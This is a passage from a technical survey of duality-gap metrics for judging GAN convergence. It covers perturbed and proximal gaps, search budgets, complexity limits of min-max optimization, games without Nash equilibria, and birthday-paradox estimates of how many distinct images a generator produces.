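The perturbation doesn't help when the generator is at a shallow local minimum of its loss and a much deeper minimum is far away, because a small perturbation won't move the search from one to the other. The perturbed gap therefore tests for a local equilibrium, although the duality gap is defined by global best replies. The perturbation also removes the usual protection against negative estimates, since the searches no longer start from the current value of M. The first row of the table above is a small example.

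Choosing σ is the main difficulty. Sidheekh and colleagues trained a GAN on the ring of eight clusters to convergence, mode collapse and divergence, and computed the estimate 50 times at each of many values of σ. The estimate rose slowly with σ for the converged GAN, but for the two failures it jumped at small σ and then leveled off. They suggest setting σ close to the standard deviation of the network's weights, a value that separated the three outcomes.

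Their main experiments on points in the plane used more noise than that, with a standard deviation twice that of the weights in each layer. This is hard to call a local perturbation, because the noise outweighs what the network has learned and the search starts closer to a random network than to the current one. The search may still work, but the saddle-point argument doesn't explain why.

### Convergence, collapse and divergence

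Sidheekh and colleagues first tried both estimates on a game in which each player chooses one number, taken from earlier work on bad stationary points. At a Nash point, the plain and perturbed estimates were 0.001 and 0.002. At a stationary point that is not a Nash equilibrium, they were 0.00 and 49.2. The perturbed search clearly escaped that point, but it may not have gone far, because the true gap there is about 515 if the paper prints the game's formula correctly.

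On the ring, spiral and grid of clusters, they varied how often each network in the classic GAN trained. The GAN converged with equal updates, suffered mode collapse with 15 discriminator updates per generator update, and diverged with 15 generator updates per discriminator update. Both estimates approached zero when the GAN converged. In nearly all the failed runs, the plain estimate was also close to zero or was less sensitive than the perturbed one, which settled or oscillated at positive values.

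This result for the plain estimate is surprising because Grnarova and colleagues had found gaps of 12 and 13 for failed GANs on the same kinds of data. Those GANs probably failed in a different way. Their generators kept switching between clusters, so the pair was far from any stationary point and the search had steep slopes to follow.

The tests on images led to the same conclusion. They covered four kinds of GAN on handwritten digits and small pictures of clothing, and a WGAN-GP on CIFAR-10 and faces, with 400 search steps each time. Two details weaken this evidence.

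- The radius was not the same for successes and failures. On CIFAR-10 and faces it was 0.01 for the convergent runs and 0.5 for the divergent ones. A larger radius raises the estimate even for a converged GAN, so part of the difference may come from the radius. The ring experiment is cleaner evidence, because it applied the same radii to all outcomes.
- The failures were extreme. To make training diverge, the researchers raised the discriminator's learning rate a hundredfold on CIFAR-10 and 5,000-fold on faces. A monitor that detects this might still miss a mild problem.

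They also used the perturbed gap to tune hyperparameters. For a GAN on the ring, they computed the gap over a grid of learning rates for the two networks. The samples looked most like the data in the region where the gap approached zero. A similar search on the 25-cluster grid found a best network size. Both searches used points in the plane, where anyone can check the samples by eye. It is less clear that the method would find good settings for an image GAN, where a full grid search would require many training runs.

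A more ambitious use was a small controller network that decides at each step whether to train the generator or the discriminator. Its inputs are the ratio of the two gradient sizes and running averages of both losses and the perturbed gap, and its reward is higher when the gap is lower. The controller was trained on a WGAN-GP for the ring, then used on the grid and on MNIST. Training was faster than with the standard five critic updates per generator update, as measured by a KL divergence on the grid and the Inception Score on MNIST. This is the most convincing of the tuning results because these scores are independent of the gap.

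### How long to search

Grnarova and colleagues trained five GANs on the ring with different learning rates and estimated the plain gap of each using searches of 500, 1,000, 1,500 and 2,000 steps. Each row of the table is one GAN, ordered from best to worst samples.

| Clusters covered | Good samples out of 2,500 | Gap, 500 steps | 1,000 steps | 1,500 steps | 2,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
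| 8 of 8 | 2,478 | 0.008 | 0.002 | 0.002 | 0.001 |
| 8 of 8 | 2,440 | 0.009 | 0.01 | 0.006 | 0.02 |
| 8 of 8 | 2,414 | 0.014 | 0.03 | 0.04 | 0.06 |
| 1 of 8 | 1,119 | 10.02 | 11.3 | 12.23 | 12.3 |
| 1 of 8 | 501 | 10.84 | 12.37 | 13.25 | 13.7 |

The ranking is the same in every column and matches the quality of the samples. Grnarova and colleagues conclude that an imperfect search does no harm in practice if the number of steps is the same for every model. This seems fair for ranking, although three of the five models are easy to tell from the other two, and the best two differ by only 0.001 at 500 steps.

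The values themselves are much less dependable. The third model's gap quadruples between 500 and 2,000 steps, so a rule such as "stop when the gap is below 0.05" would give different answers for the same networks. The best model's gap falls, which must be due to noise from the samples or the optimizer, because a longer search that works can only find a stronger opponent. The worst model's gap is still rising at the end. It grows by 2.9 after the first 500 steps, which is more than the maximum JSD, so the error bound gives no useful guarantee at 500 steps.

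Sidheekh and colleagues found a similar drift on one side of the estimate. For collapsed and diverged GANs, the value against the worst discriminator stopped changing after about 200 steps. For a converged GAN, it kept rising slowly before leveling off, presumably because the last small flaws in a good generator take longest to find. The search budget therefore matters most for converged GANs, which are the models one would most like to compare.

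In the one-dimensional Gaussian test, Grnarova and colleagues also compared estimates from a short search with estimates from a longer one, in which both opponents trained until they stopped improving. The two sets of estimates correlated at 0.89, and those from the longer search correlated at 0.92 with estimates based on a fine grid.

### Opponents from saved checkpoints

Grnarova and colleagues also tried choosing the opponents from saved checkpoints, which takes less compute than searching for them. This method doesn't follow gradients, so it can't get stuck at a stationary point. Suppose training on game B starts with the generator at θ = 0.5 and spirals in to the origin. An old checkpoint with θ = 0.5 lowers the objective to −0.25, so the estimate is at least 0.25, whereas a plain search gives 0.

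The estimate is still well below the true gap of 1, though, because training never visited the best reply. If the saved checkpoints come only from the end of the run, they all lie near the origin and the estimate is again close to 0. Sidheekh and colleagues object more generally that there is no reason to expect the worst opponent for the current network to have appeared earlier in training. Checkpoints are probably most useful as extra candidates alongside a gradient search, since the stronger of two opponents always gives the better estimate.

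### What complexity theory says

Complexity theory limits how much a better algorithm could help, but the limits are different for finding a solution than for checking one.

*The Complexity of Constrained Min-Max Optimization* (Daskalakis, Skoulakis and Zampetakis, 2020) studies pairs in which neither player can gain more than ε by moving a distance of at most δ. How hard these pairs are to find depends on δ. Suppose ε is 0.01, and the objective's slope is at most 1 and changes at a rate of at most 1. If δ is below 0.01, every pair qualifies, because neither player can gain more than 0.01 from such a short move. If δ is below about 0.14, a qualifying pair always exists. If δ covers the whole range, there may be no qualifying pair, and even deciding whether there is one is NP-hard.

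In the middle case, the task is equivalent to finding a point that a step of gradient descent-ascent leaves almost unchanged. This requirement is weak, and the origin of game B meets it. Daskalakis and colleagues proved that finding such a point is still PPAD-complete. PPAD is a class of problems that always have a solution, but the known ways of finding one can amount to following an exponentially long path. Computing Nash equilibria of general two-player games is also among the hardest problems in the class, and researchers doubt that a fast algorithm exists for it.

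Ordinary minimization is much easier because the loss falls with every improving move. The loss therefore measures how far the search has come, and the path can't return to its start. In a game, one player's moves lower the value and the other's raise it, so the same values can recur along a long path, and the path can form a cycle, as in game A.

The 2020 proof did not directly apply to GANs. It relied on coupled constraints, under which one player's position limits where the other may go, whereas a generator's weights don't restrict a discriminator's. The case of independent players stayed open until February 2026, when *The Complexity of Min-Max Optimization with Product Constraints* (Bernasconi and Castiglioni, 2026) proved that the problem is PPAD-hard for them too.

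In May, *Min-Max Optimization Requires Exponentially Many Queries* (Bernasconi, Castiglioni and colleagues, 2026) showed that any algorithm that learns about the objective only by querying its value and gradient at chosen points needs, in the worst case, a number of queries that grows exponentially with the number of parameters. Unlike the earlier hardness results, this one does not rely on unproved beliefs about PPAD. In June, *The Complexity of Min-Max Optimization for Quadratic Polynomials* (Bernasconi, Castiglioni and colleagues, 2026) showed that PPAD-hardness holds even for quadratic objectives like game B, provided there are many variables.

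*CLS Hardness of 2D Min-Max Optimization with Product Constraints* (Kalavasis, Patsilinakos and colleagues, October 2026) proved a weaker limit for games with one variable per player. Any deterministic algorithm must ask a number of questions that grows at least as fast as 1/√ε, so a hundred times more accuracy can require ten times as many questions. The paper's objective is pieced together from polynomials and built to be difficult, and game B itself remains easy.

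All of these results concern finding a solution. They help to explain why GAN training may never reach even a stationary point, but estimating the duality gap is a different task, because the pair is already given and one only has to check it. How hard the check is depends on what one wants to know:

- To check that a pair is stationary, one computes the gradients, which is fast.
- To check that a player is at a local optimum can already be NP-hard for a quadratic function of many variables, a 1987 result of Murty and Kabadi that *On Tractable Φ-Equilibria in Non-Concave Games* (2024) applies to several kinds of equilibrium.
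- To compute the duality gap, one needs the value of each player's global best reply, and no efficient method can guarantee even a close approximation of that for general objectives.

A gradient search for an opponent is an ordinary minimization, so it will reach a stationary point in reasonable time, but the opponent it finds there is not guaranteed to be strong. The perturbed gap makes a weak opponent less likely but does not rule one out.

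These worst-case results don't show that the gap of any particular GAN is hard to estimate. Training an ordinary neural network is also intractable in the worst case, but it usually works. The results do rule out a general-purpose estimator with a proven small ε, which the error bound would need.

### Training on the gap itself

Grnarova and colleagues train on the gap in *Generative Minimization Networks*, which requires estimating it at every training step. They copy both networks and optimize each copy for k steps, typically 10, against the original of the other network. They then hold the copies fixed and update the two originals to lower the estimated gap.

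In game A, L = θψ, this stops the circling even with a short search. With step size h for both the search and the training, the opponents are ψ + khθ and θ − khψ, and the updates become

θ ← (1 − kh²)θ − hψ

ψ ← (1 − kh²)ψ + hθ.

Without the search (k = 0), these are the ordinary simultaneous steps, which spiral outward. The search adds the term −kh², which pulls both players toward the origin. With h = 0.1 and k = 10, the distance from the equilibrium shrinks by about 9% per step. With k = 1, the method matches the trial step in ExtraAdam, and the distance shrinks much more slowly.

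For the general case, Grnarova and colleagues prove convergence to an equilibrium at which the generated and real distributions match. The proof assumes that the game is convex for the generator and concave for the discriminator, and that a perfect generator can reproduce each real example from noise matched to that example. The first assumption fails for neural networks. They approximate the second with BigBiGAN, a GAN with an additional network that maps images back to noise.

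On images, training the same BigBiGAN architecture on the gap gave a lower (better) FID than ordinary training in all six comparisons, for example 22.14 against 24.41 on CIFAR-10 and 6.11 against 10.56 on MNIST. Training an already trained GAN further on the gap also helped. But each update includes ten search steps for each copied network, so the same number of training steps takes far more computation.

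Grnarova and colleagues trained GANs to reduce the estimated duality gap, and found that it was lower and steadier than for ordinary GANs. This is weak evidence that the gap remains informative after a GAN has trained on it, since lowering it was the aim of the training. The FID scores are better evidence because no network trained on them, and they suggest that the estimated gap was still a useful guide in these experiments.

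One of their own small examples shows how far the estimate can be from the true gap. The objective is −3x² − y² + 4xy, where x is the minimizing player, and training on the estimated gap converges to the origin. They count this as a success because the origin is the solution when x moves first. The estimated gap there is exactly 0 because neither search can move, but the true gap is infinite because x could lower −3x² without limit. As in game B, training has minimized the k-step estimate by reaching a point where a short search finds no improvement.

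The controller of Sidheekh and colleagues carries a similar risk. Its reward is 5/(gap + 0.00001), so lowering the gap from 0.01 to 0.001 raises the reward from about 500 to about 5,000. A change of that size in the gap is well within the drift in the step-count study, and a slightly negative estimate would turn the reward into a large penalty. Averaging over the run reduces these swings, but the controller still gets its strongest signals where the estimate is least accurate.

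An estimated gap used for training or tuning is worth checking with a different search, such as one with more steps, a larger perturbation or freshly initialized opponents. If the estimate stays low under a search that training never used, the true gap is much more likely to be low.

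## When no Nash equilibrium exists: the proximal duality gap

A longer or noisier search brings the estimated duality gap closer to the true one, but even the true gap is zero only at a Nash equilibrium, and some games don't have one. In game B, training settles at the Stackelberg solution, the origin, where the true gap is 1. If image GANs resemble game B, their gap may stay high no matter how good the generator gets.

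### Freezing the discriminator

In *GANs May Have No Nash Equilibria*, Farnia and Ozdaglar (2020) tested whether trained GANs are at a Nash equilibrium. They used a Wasserstein GAN with clipped weights, a WGAN-GP and a classic GAN with spectral normalization, each on MNIST and on the CelebA dataset of celebrity faces. After 200,000 generator steps, they froze the discriminator and trained the generator for another 10,000 steps. At a Nash equilibrium, this extra training could not lower the generator's loss.

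In all six experiments, the generator's loss fell rapidly from the start while the images lost their quality completely.

The final pairs were therefore not at a Nash equilibrium, but one could still have existed nearby. In game A, suppose θ is 0 and ψ is frozen at 0.01. The generator then moves to −1, as far from the data as it can get, even though this lowers its loss by only 0.01. So the generator can ruin its samples even when it starts from a pair that is almost at equilibrium.

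The curvature of the generator's loss is better evidence. Sidheekh and colleagues repeated the test in their 2021 paper with spectrally normalized GANs on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and CelebA, and also computed the largest eigenvalues of the generator's Hessian. Some were negative, as Berard and colleagues had found for other GANs, so the generator was not at a local minimum of its loss.

### A generator that cannot reach the data

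If some allowed generator reproduces the data exactly, a Nash equilibrium exists. That generator forms an equilibrium with a constant discriminator, which gives every input the same score. The discriminator can't improve because the real and generated distributions are identical, and the generator can't improve because all generators do equally well against a constant score.

Farnia and Ozdaglar consider this equilibrium of little practical interest. In training, the data are a finite set of examples, so a generator that matched them exactly would only have memorized them. Regularization also often makes an exact match impossible.

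They therefore studied a generator that can't reach the data. The data are Gaussian, centered on 0, with a standard deviation above 1 in every direction. The generator is Wz + u, where z is standard Gaussian noise. It can shift its samples freely through u, but W may not stretch the noise by more than a factor of 1 in any direction, so the samples are always too narrow. Farnia and Ozdaglar proved that there is no Nash equilibrium for:

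- the classic GAN and many relatives of it, with an unlimited discriminator and as many noise dimensions as data dimensions
- the one-dimensional Wasserstein GAN
- a Wasserstein GAN that uses squared distances.

A one-dimensional example shows why. Let the data be N(0, 4), a Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 4, and let the generator be wz + u with w between −1 and 1. With a Lipschitz critic f, the objective is

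L = E[f(x)] − E[f(wz + u)].

The best generator has w = 1 and u = 0, so its samples follow N(0, 1). Moving each data point x to x/2 turns the data into these samples. The average distance moved is √(2/π), or about 0.80, which is the Wasserstein distance.

The best critic for this generator is f(x) = |x|, because real data are relatively more common far from 0. With this critic frozen, the generator can lower its loss by shifting its samples to either side.

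| Shift u | L with the critic frozen | True distance from the data |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| 1 | 0.43 | 1.17 |
| 2 | −0.42 | 2.02 |
| 3 | −1.40 | 3.00 |

The loss falls as the distance rises, much as in the six image experiments. Other values of w and u have the same problem. The data are always wider than the samples, so the best critic slopes upward on both sides, and a large enough shift always lowers the loss.

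### The duality gap in this game

The duality gap is infinite for the best generator and its best critic because L is unbounded below as u grows. Limiting u to between −5 and 5 would reduce the gap to 4.2.

No pair has a gap below 0.80. Suppose the generator keeps w = 1 and draws u at random from N(0, 3). The variances add up to 4, so the samples match the data exactly and, for any critic, L averages 0 over the draws of u. At least one value of u must then give an L of 0 or less, so the second term of the gap, the value against the worst generator, is never above 0. The first term is the Wasserstein distance, which is at least 0.80 for every generator with fixed w and u, and subtracting the second term cannot lower it.

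The best generator reaches a gap of 0.80 when paired with a constant critic. So someone who chose the checkpoint with the lowest gap would pick a useless critic over the ideal one.

The generator with a random u and the constant critic form a mixed equilibrium, with a gap of 0. For some games between neural networks, *A Limited-Capacity Minimax Theorem for Non-Convex Games* (2020) shows that a small mixture comes close to such an equilibrium, and that one larger network can reproduce the mixture. Here a single generator can reproduce it with a second noise input z′, since z + √3·z′ follows N(0, 4). But this generator exceeds the original limit on spread, so the equilibrium belongs to a different game. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) also points out that, for GANs in general, the existence of an equilibrium does not make training converge.

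The method for training on the gap itself has the same limit. When no exact equilibrium exists, Grnarova and colleagues assume in an appendix that some pair has a gap of at most ε on every example. In the N(0, 4) game, ε can't be below 0.80, so the assumption would allow quite a large error.

An equilibrium can exist even when the generator can't match the data. Farnia and Ozdaglar also consider the reverse case, where the generator's samples are always more spread out than the data. If the data are N(0, ¼) and |w| must be at least 1, the best generator is again N(0, 1), but the best critic is now −|x|. This critic scores points near 0 highest, so the generator gains nothing by moving away from N(0, 1). The pair is a Nash equilibrium with a duality gap of 0, although the generator is 0.40 from the data.

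Whether a Nash equilibrium exists also depends on the discriminator's design. *On the Nash equilibrium of moment-matching GANs for stationary Gaussian processes* (2022) describes another Gaussian game without an equilibrium, then looks for discriminator features that would restore one.

### Letting the discriminator respond

A frozen discriminator is an unrealistic opponent, since in real training it would respond as the generator moved. Under the Stackelberg notion it responds without any limit. *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* (2026), a textbook, treats GANs this way. Farnia and Ozdaglar proposed a compromise, in which the discriminator may respond but pays for how far it moves:

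L^λ(θ, ψ) = the largest value of L(θ, ψ′) − λ·‖D_ψ′ − D_ψ‖² over all ψ′.

This is the proximal objective. The squared distance between two discriminators is the average, over real data, of the squared difference between their gradients with respect to the input. A pair is a λ-proximal equilibrium if it is a Nash equilibrium of the game with objective L^λ. When λ is very large, the penalty on distance keeps the discriminator from responding, and the definition becomes that of a Nash equilibrium. At λ = 0 there is no penalty, which gives a Stackelberg equilibrium. A proximal equilibrium for one value of λ is also one for every smaller value.

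The formula above follows Sidheekh and colleagues. Farnia and Ozdaglar use λ/2 in place of λ, so their λ = 0.1 corresponds to λ = 0.05 here.

In game B, one can use (ψ′ − ψ)² as the squared distance. Suppose the pair is at the origin and the generator moves to θ. The discriminator's best response is 2θ/(2 + λ), which gives

L^λ(θ, 0) = θ²(2 − λ)/(2 + λ).

If λ is 2 or less, the generator can't lower the objective below 0 by moving, so the origin is a proximal equilibrium. If λ is above 2, the discriminator responds too weakly to prevent this, and the generator lowers the objective most by moving to 1 or −1.

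Farnia and Ozdaglar then repeated their six image experiments with the proximal objective. They again kept the trained discriminator as the reference point, but let it adjust for 50 steps before each generator step. In five of the experiments, the objective and the images changed little. In the sixth, WGAN-GP on CelebA, the objective still fell, but only a third as far as before. This suggests that most of these GANs were close to a local proximal equilibrium.

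GANs trained on the proximal objective from the start had higher Inception Scores on CIFAR-10 than ordinarily trained GANs in all four comparisons, including 5.72 versus 5.12 for one spectrally normalized GAN and 4.23 versus 2.52 for one Wasserstein GAN. But the discriminator took 20 steps per generator step in proximal training and only five in ordinary training, so the extra discriminator training may explain some of the gain.

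### Proximal equilibria can also fail to exist

Sidheekh and colleagues describe a proximal equilibrium as guaranteed to exist, which is too strong for λ above 0. For the ordinary Wasserstein GAN, Farnia and Ozdaglar's existence theorem requires that turning the data into generated samples moves every point by at least some minimum distance, which determines λ. In the N(0, 4) game, the point at 0 doesn't move, so the theorem doesn't cover any positive λ.

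That game has no proximal equilibrium for any positive λ. Suppose we start with the best generator and the critic |x|, then shift the generator by a small amount u. If the critic doesn't change, L falls by about 0.40u². The critic's only useful response is to lower its slope between 0 and 2u. When u is small enough, this recovers only about 0.13u³/λ, so the generator still gains from the shift.

The generator's best shift is u = 2λ, which gives it a net gain of about 0.53λ². At λ = 0.1 the gain is roughly 0.005, which is small compared with the distance of 0.80. So the pair violates the equilibrium condition only slightly, and a measure of how far a pair is from equilibrium can still be useful here.

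### The proximal duality gap

Sidheekh and colleagues built such a measure by replacing L with L^λ in the second term of the duality gap:

DG^λ(θ, ψ) = max L(θ, ψ′) − min L^λ(θ′, ψ).

The first term is still the minimax loss. The second still searches for the generator that does best against the discriminator, but the discriminator can now adjust in response, subject to a penalty. This can only raise the second term, which is subtracted, so the proximal gap is never larger than the ordinary one.

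At the origin of game B, the first term is 0 and the proximal gap is 0 for λ up to 2. Above that it is

(λ − 2)/(λ + 2),

which is 0.67 at λ = 10 and 0.96 at λ = 100, and tends to the ordinary gap of 1. Whether the origin counts as converged therefore depends on how freely the discriminator may respond. For the best pair in the N(0, 4) game, the proximal gap at λ = 0.1 is about 0.005, while the ordinary gap is infinite.

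The measure also has a lower bound in terms of the match with the data. Let κ be the smallest divergence from the data that any allowed generator can achieve. A discriminator that pays to respond can't do better than one that responds freely, so L^λ for a rival generator is never higher than that generator's minimax loss. The second term is therefore at most the lowest minimax loss available, and subtracting it from the first gives

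DG^λ ≥ divergence − κ.

The divergence is the JSD for the classic GAN and the Wasserstein distance for the Wasserstein GAN. If some allowed generator matches the data, κ is 0 and the bound is the same as for the ordinary gap.

Sidheekh and colleagues also give an upper bound, which the ordinary gap lacks. If a generator can match the data and the discriminator never has to move farther than a distance δ to respond, the proximal gap exceeds the divergence by at most λδ². They conclude that a perfect generator must have a proximal gap close to zero, but that follows only if λδ² is small. In game A with θ = 0 and ψ = 0.5, the generator is perfect and the proximal gap is 0.025 at λ = 0.1, but 0.475 at λ = 10.

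### How to estimate it

Sidheekh and colleagues estimate the proximal duality gap the same way as the ordinary gap, but with an extra loop inside the generator's search. Before each step of the copied generator, they start from the original discriminator and take 20 steps to increase L minus the penalty. They then move the copied generator one step to decrease L against this adjusted discriminator.

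If the adjusted discriminator is the unique best response, the slope of L^λ with respect to the generator equals the slope of L at that discriminator, so there is no need to differentiate through the 20 steps of the extra loop. Farnia and Ozdaglar prove this equality when λ is large enough compared with the curvature of the objective. The experiments use a small λ, and nobody has checked that the condition holds for these networks.

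Both opponents train for ten passes over 5,000 examples set aside for the search. With the published batch sizes, this is about 100 steps for MNIST and CIFAR-10 and 400 for CelebA, and every generator step requires 20 further discriminator steps. Even so, Sidheekh and colleagues report that the total time is comparable to the time for the ordinary gap. The time rises quickly if each generator step requires more discriminator steps.

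An imperfect search for the ordinary gap always makes the estimate too low, apart from sampling noise. The proximal estimate can be too low if there are too few generator steps, or too high if there are too few inner discriminator steps, which leave the response too weak. The search can also get stuck where the slopes are zero. This happens at the origin of game B with λ = 10, where the estimate is 0 instead of 0.67. The perturbed gap adds noise to avoid this, but the proximal algorithm starts from the current weights without adding noise.

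### Correlation with FID

Sidheekh and colleagues tested the measure on a Wasserstein GAN with clipped weights and on a classic GAN with spectral normalization, using λ = 0.1. As the GANs converged, the proximal gap leveled off close to zero, while the ordinary gap did not track training progress. The table gives the correlation of each gap with FID during training.

| GAN | Dataset | Ordinary gap | Proximal gap |
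|---|---|---|---|
| Wasserstein | MNIST | 0.845 | 0.957 |
| Wasserstein | CIFAR-10 | 0.213 | 0.738 |
| Wasserstein | CelebA | 0.263 | 0.699 |
| Classic | MNIST | 0.207 | 0.942 |
| Classic | CIFAR-10 | 0.293 | 0.661 |
| Classic | CelebA | 0.638 | 0.929 |

The proximal gap does better in every row, often by a wide margin. It also correlates more strongly with the Inception Score in all six cases, although for the classic GAN on CIFAR-10 the correlation only strengthens from −0.368 to −0.463.

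The comparison leaves out the minimax loss, which the researchers already compute as the first term of the proximal gap. When Grnarova and colleagues introduced the ordinary gap, they found that the minimax loss correlated with FID at 0.85 to 0.94 for four GANs on CIFAR-10. The proximal gap's correlations on the same dataset were lower, at 0.738 and 0.661, though the networks and search procedures differed. Without the minimax loss in the table, readers can't tell whether the proximal gap does well because it covers more kinds of equilibrium or because it gives the discriminator less weight.

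Game A suggests that the second explanation could account for a lot. For λ up to ½, the proximal gap there is

|θ| + λψ².

On a circle of radius 0.5, the correlation with the generator's distance from the data is only 0.20 for the ordinary gap but above 0.99 for the proximal gap at λ = 0.1. The game has a Nash equilibrium, but training never reaches it, so the improvement comes entirely from the smaller contribution of ψ.

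This makes the proximal gap less useful for detecting circling. Twice per turn, when θ passes through 0, it drops to 0.025 while the parameters are still moving at full speed. The ordinary gap never falls below 0.5. A plot over many checkpoints would still show the oscillation, but a single reading could be mistaken for convergence.

### Choosing λ and the update ratio

Sidheekh and colleagues measured the proximal gap of their converged Wasserstein GANs while varying λ from 0.01 to 1,000,000. The gap stayed close to zero for λ between 0.01 and 1 on all three datasets. It rose sharply once λ passed about 10 on CIFAR-10 and CelebA, and about 10,000 on MNIST. They recommend values below 1 and suggest that the GAN trained on MNIST was closer to a Nash equilibrium.

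The difference in thresholds may partly reflect the scale of the critics' scores. Multiplying all of a critic's scores by K multiplies the objective by K and the penalty by K², so a critic with slopes 100 times smaller needs a λ 100 times larger for the same effect. The MNIST networks had a quarter as many channels as the others, and all the critics had the same limit on their weights, so the MNIST critic could well have had much smaller slopes.

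The sweep also covered only successful GANs. It shows that small values of λ don't cause false alarms for them, but a good value must also separate successes from failures, which the sweep didn't test.

In a tuning experiment, the team trained a Wasserstein GAN on MNIST for 20 epochs at each of a range of update ratios, from ten generator updates per critic update to ten critic updates per generator update. As the share of critic updates rose, the samples got worse and the proximal gap grew, so the gap identified the better settings. This is a fairly easy test, though, because anyone can see which digits look bad. The bad settings may also have had too little generator training. If the critic updates on every batch, ten critic updates per generator update allows only about 200 generator updates in 20 epochs.

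### What a value near zero means

When no generator in the class can match the data, a proximal gap near zero means that the generator is close to the best in its class, which may still be far from the data. In the N(0, 4) game, the generator with a proximal gap of 0.005 is 0.80 away from the data. For photographs, κ is unknown, so one can't convert the proximal gap into a distance from the data.

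Because κ depends on the generator's architecture, the proximal duality gap can also give a weaker model a better score. With N(0, 1) again as the generated distribution and λ = 0, the gap is 0 if the architecture allows w up to 1. If it allows w up to 1.5, the gap is 0.40 because a better generator is available, even though the samples are identical. The minimax loss is 0.80 in both cases, so it is the safer choice for comparing generators with different architectures.

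At λ = 0 the discriminator drops out of the formula because it can move anywhere without penalty. The measure is then the generator's minimax loss minus the lowest minimax loss in its class. A value of 0 means that the generator has reached that minimum, but not that the discriminator is playing a best reply, which a Stackelberg equilibrium also requires. Sidheekh and colleagues nevertheless say that a value of 0 identifies a Stackelberg equilibrium, and they call λ = 0 the ideal choice apart from the computation it takes. In game B, the pair θ = 0 and ψ = 1 has a proximal gap of 0 at λ = 0, even though the discriminator could raise the objective from −2 to 0 by moving to the origin.

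With a small positive λ, the measure depends on the discriminator again, but still almost entirely on the generator. For the same pair, the proximal gap is about 0.11 at λ = 0.1, while the ordinary gap is 7. In a Wasserstein GAN whose critic obeys the Lipschitz constraint, the slopes of two critics differ by at most 2, so the current critic can add at most 4λ to the measure. At λ = 0.1 that is 0.4, compared with exact distances of about 25 between sets of CIFAR-10 images in the experiments of Mallasto and colleagues.

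A small λ also makes the second term hard to compute, because finding the generator with the lowest minimax loss is the GAN problem itself. In practice, the search continues training from the current weights for a few hundred steps at most. If the generator makes flawless images of cats but none of dogs, and this further training doesn't change that, the two terms are nearly equal and the estimate is close to zero, even if the same architecture could produce both animals. A low estimate may therefore mean only that a little more training of this kind wouldn't help.

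Sidheekh and colleagues leave open how to choose λ and how to put values from different GAN objectives on the same scale. Any comparison between objectives needs a common scale, because the JSD can't exceed 0.693, while the Wasserstein distance has no upper limit and changes with the units of the data. A proximal gap of 0.5 would be a serious failure for a classic GAN but could be negligible for a Wasserstein GAN.

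Nobody seems to have independently replicated the proximal gap's results, and there is little sign that people use it. Later work has used the ordinary duality gap instead. *Conditional generative modeling for de novo protein design with hierarchical functions* monitors it while training a GAN to generate protein sequences, to check for convergence and mode collapse. The paper also directly compares the diversity of generated and real sequences, and checks that the generated ones aren't too close to the training set.

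## Does reaching an equilibrium mean the data distribution was learned?

A duality gap of zero guarantees that the generator matches the data distribution only if the discriminator can output any value at each point and the loss is averaged over the whole data distribution. A real discriminator has a limited number of parameters and trains on a finite set of examples. With either limit, a GAN can be at equilibrium while its output leaves out most of the data distribution.

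### What a limited discriminator misses

Game A shows the problem with one parameter per player. Suppose the real data are spread evenly between −1 and 1 instead of all being 0. Because the discriminator is a straight line, the objective depends only on the average of the samples, so it is still θψ. The pair θ = 0 and ψ = 0 is a Nash equilibrium with a duality gap of zero, even though the generator outputs only one point in that range.

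Arora, Ge and colleagues (2017), in *Generalization and Equilibrium in Generative Adversarial Nets (GANs)*, proved a general version of this. They compare two distributions μ and ν using only discriminators with p parameters:

d(μ, ν) = the largest value of E[h(D(x))] over μ + E[h(1 − D(x))] over ν − 2h(½).

Here h(t) is t for a Wasserstein GAN and, for the classic GAN, a logarithm adjusted so that it can't fall to minus infinity. The quantity d is called the neural net divergence. If the discriminator could be any function and h were the unadjusted logarithm, d would be twice the JSD.

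Suppose h stays between −Δ and Δ, and let S limit how fast h(D(x)) can change as the discriminator's parameters change. Draw n samples from μ, and let μ̂ be the distribution that outputs each of those n samples equally often. Then there is a universal constant c such that, if

n ≥ c · p · Δ² · log(S·p/ε) / ε²,

d(μ, μ̂) is at most ε with probability at least 1 − e^(−p). With everything except p fixed, a generator therefore needs only about p log p distinct outputs to satisfy every discriminator of that size to within ε. Giving the discriminator more real data doesn't help, because the limit comes from its number of parameters.

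The proof has three steps:

1. Fix one discriminator before drawing the n samples. Its average over them is probably close to its average over all the data, and the chance of an error above ε shrinks exponentially as n grows.
2. Discriminators with nearly equal parameters give nearly equal outputs, so it is enough to check a fine grid of them. The number of grid points is exponential in p, apart from a logarithmic factor in the exponent.
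3. Multiply the number of grid points by the chance of an error at each one. Once n is above the bound, the product is tiny, so with high probability no discriminator can tell the n samples from the full distribution.

If this generator is paired with a discriminator that outputs ½ everywhere, the duality gap is at most ε, because every generator does equally well against a constant discriminator and no other discriminator can gain more than ε. But if the data are continuous, the JSD is log 2, the same value as for a generator that has failed completely.

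Arora and colleagues use a similar construction to prove that approximate equilibria exist. The construction mixes about p log p generators, each of which may output just one image. They show that a single network with roughly p² parameters can reproduce this mixture.

For a discriminator with a million parameters, p log p is about 14 million, before the constant and the division by ε². That is very few compared with all possible photographs, but far more than the 50,000 training images in CIFAR-10. The theorem therefore doesn't prove that 50,000 outputs would fool such a discriminator, because it might memorize them. The theorem also doesn't show that training ends at one of these poor equilibria.

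### Counting distinct images with the birthday paradox

In *Do GANs actually learn the distribution?*, Arora and Zhang (2017) tested whether real GANs lack variety in this way by estimating how many distinct images a generator can produce. Among 23 people, two probably share a birthday, because they form 253 pairs. Likewise, if a generator can produce N distinct images, duplicates start to appear in batches of roughly √N.

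Arora and Zhang draw a batch, use an automated similarity measure to pick the 20 closest pairs, and look through them for near-duplicates. They repeat this to find the batch size at which about half the batches contain a duplicate.

If all N images are equally likely, a batch of s images contains a duplicate with probability of about

1 − e^(−s²/2N).

Setting this probability to ½ gives N = 0.72 s². For DCGAN, an early convolutional GAN, a batch of about 400 faces had an even chance of containing a duplicate, so N is about 115,000. Arora and Zhang use the rougher estimate N = s², which gives 160,000. They also found duplicates in 90% of batches of 640. The formula then gives an N of about 89,000, which roughly agrees with the estimate from batches of 400.

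| GAN and data | Batch size for even odds | Estimated distinct images (s²) | Training images |
|---|---|---|---|
| DCGAN, faces | 400 | 160,000 | 200,000 |
| Mixture of three DCGANs, faces | 400 | 160,000 | 200,000 |
| ALI, faces | 1,000 | 1,000,000 | 200,000 |
| Stacked GAN, airplanes, birds, deer or ships | 500 | 250,000 | 5,000 per class |
| Stacked GAN, dogs | 300 | 90,000 | 5,000 |
| Stacked GAN, horses | 200 | 40,000 | 5,000 |
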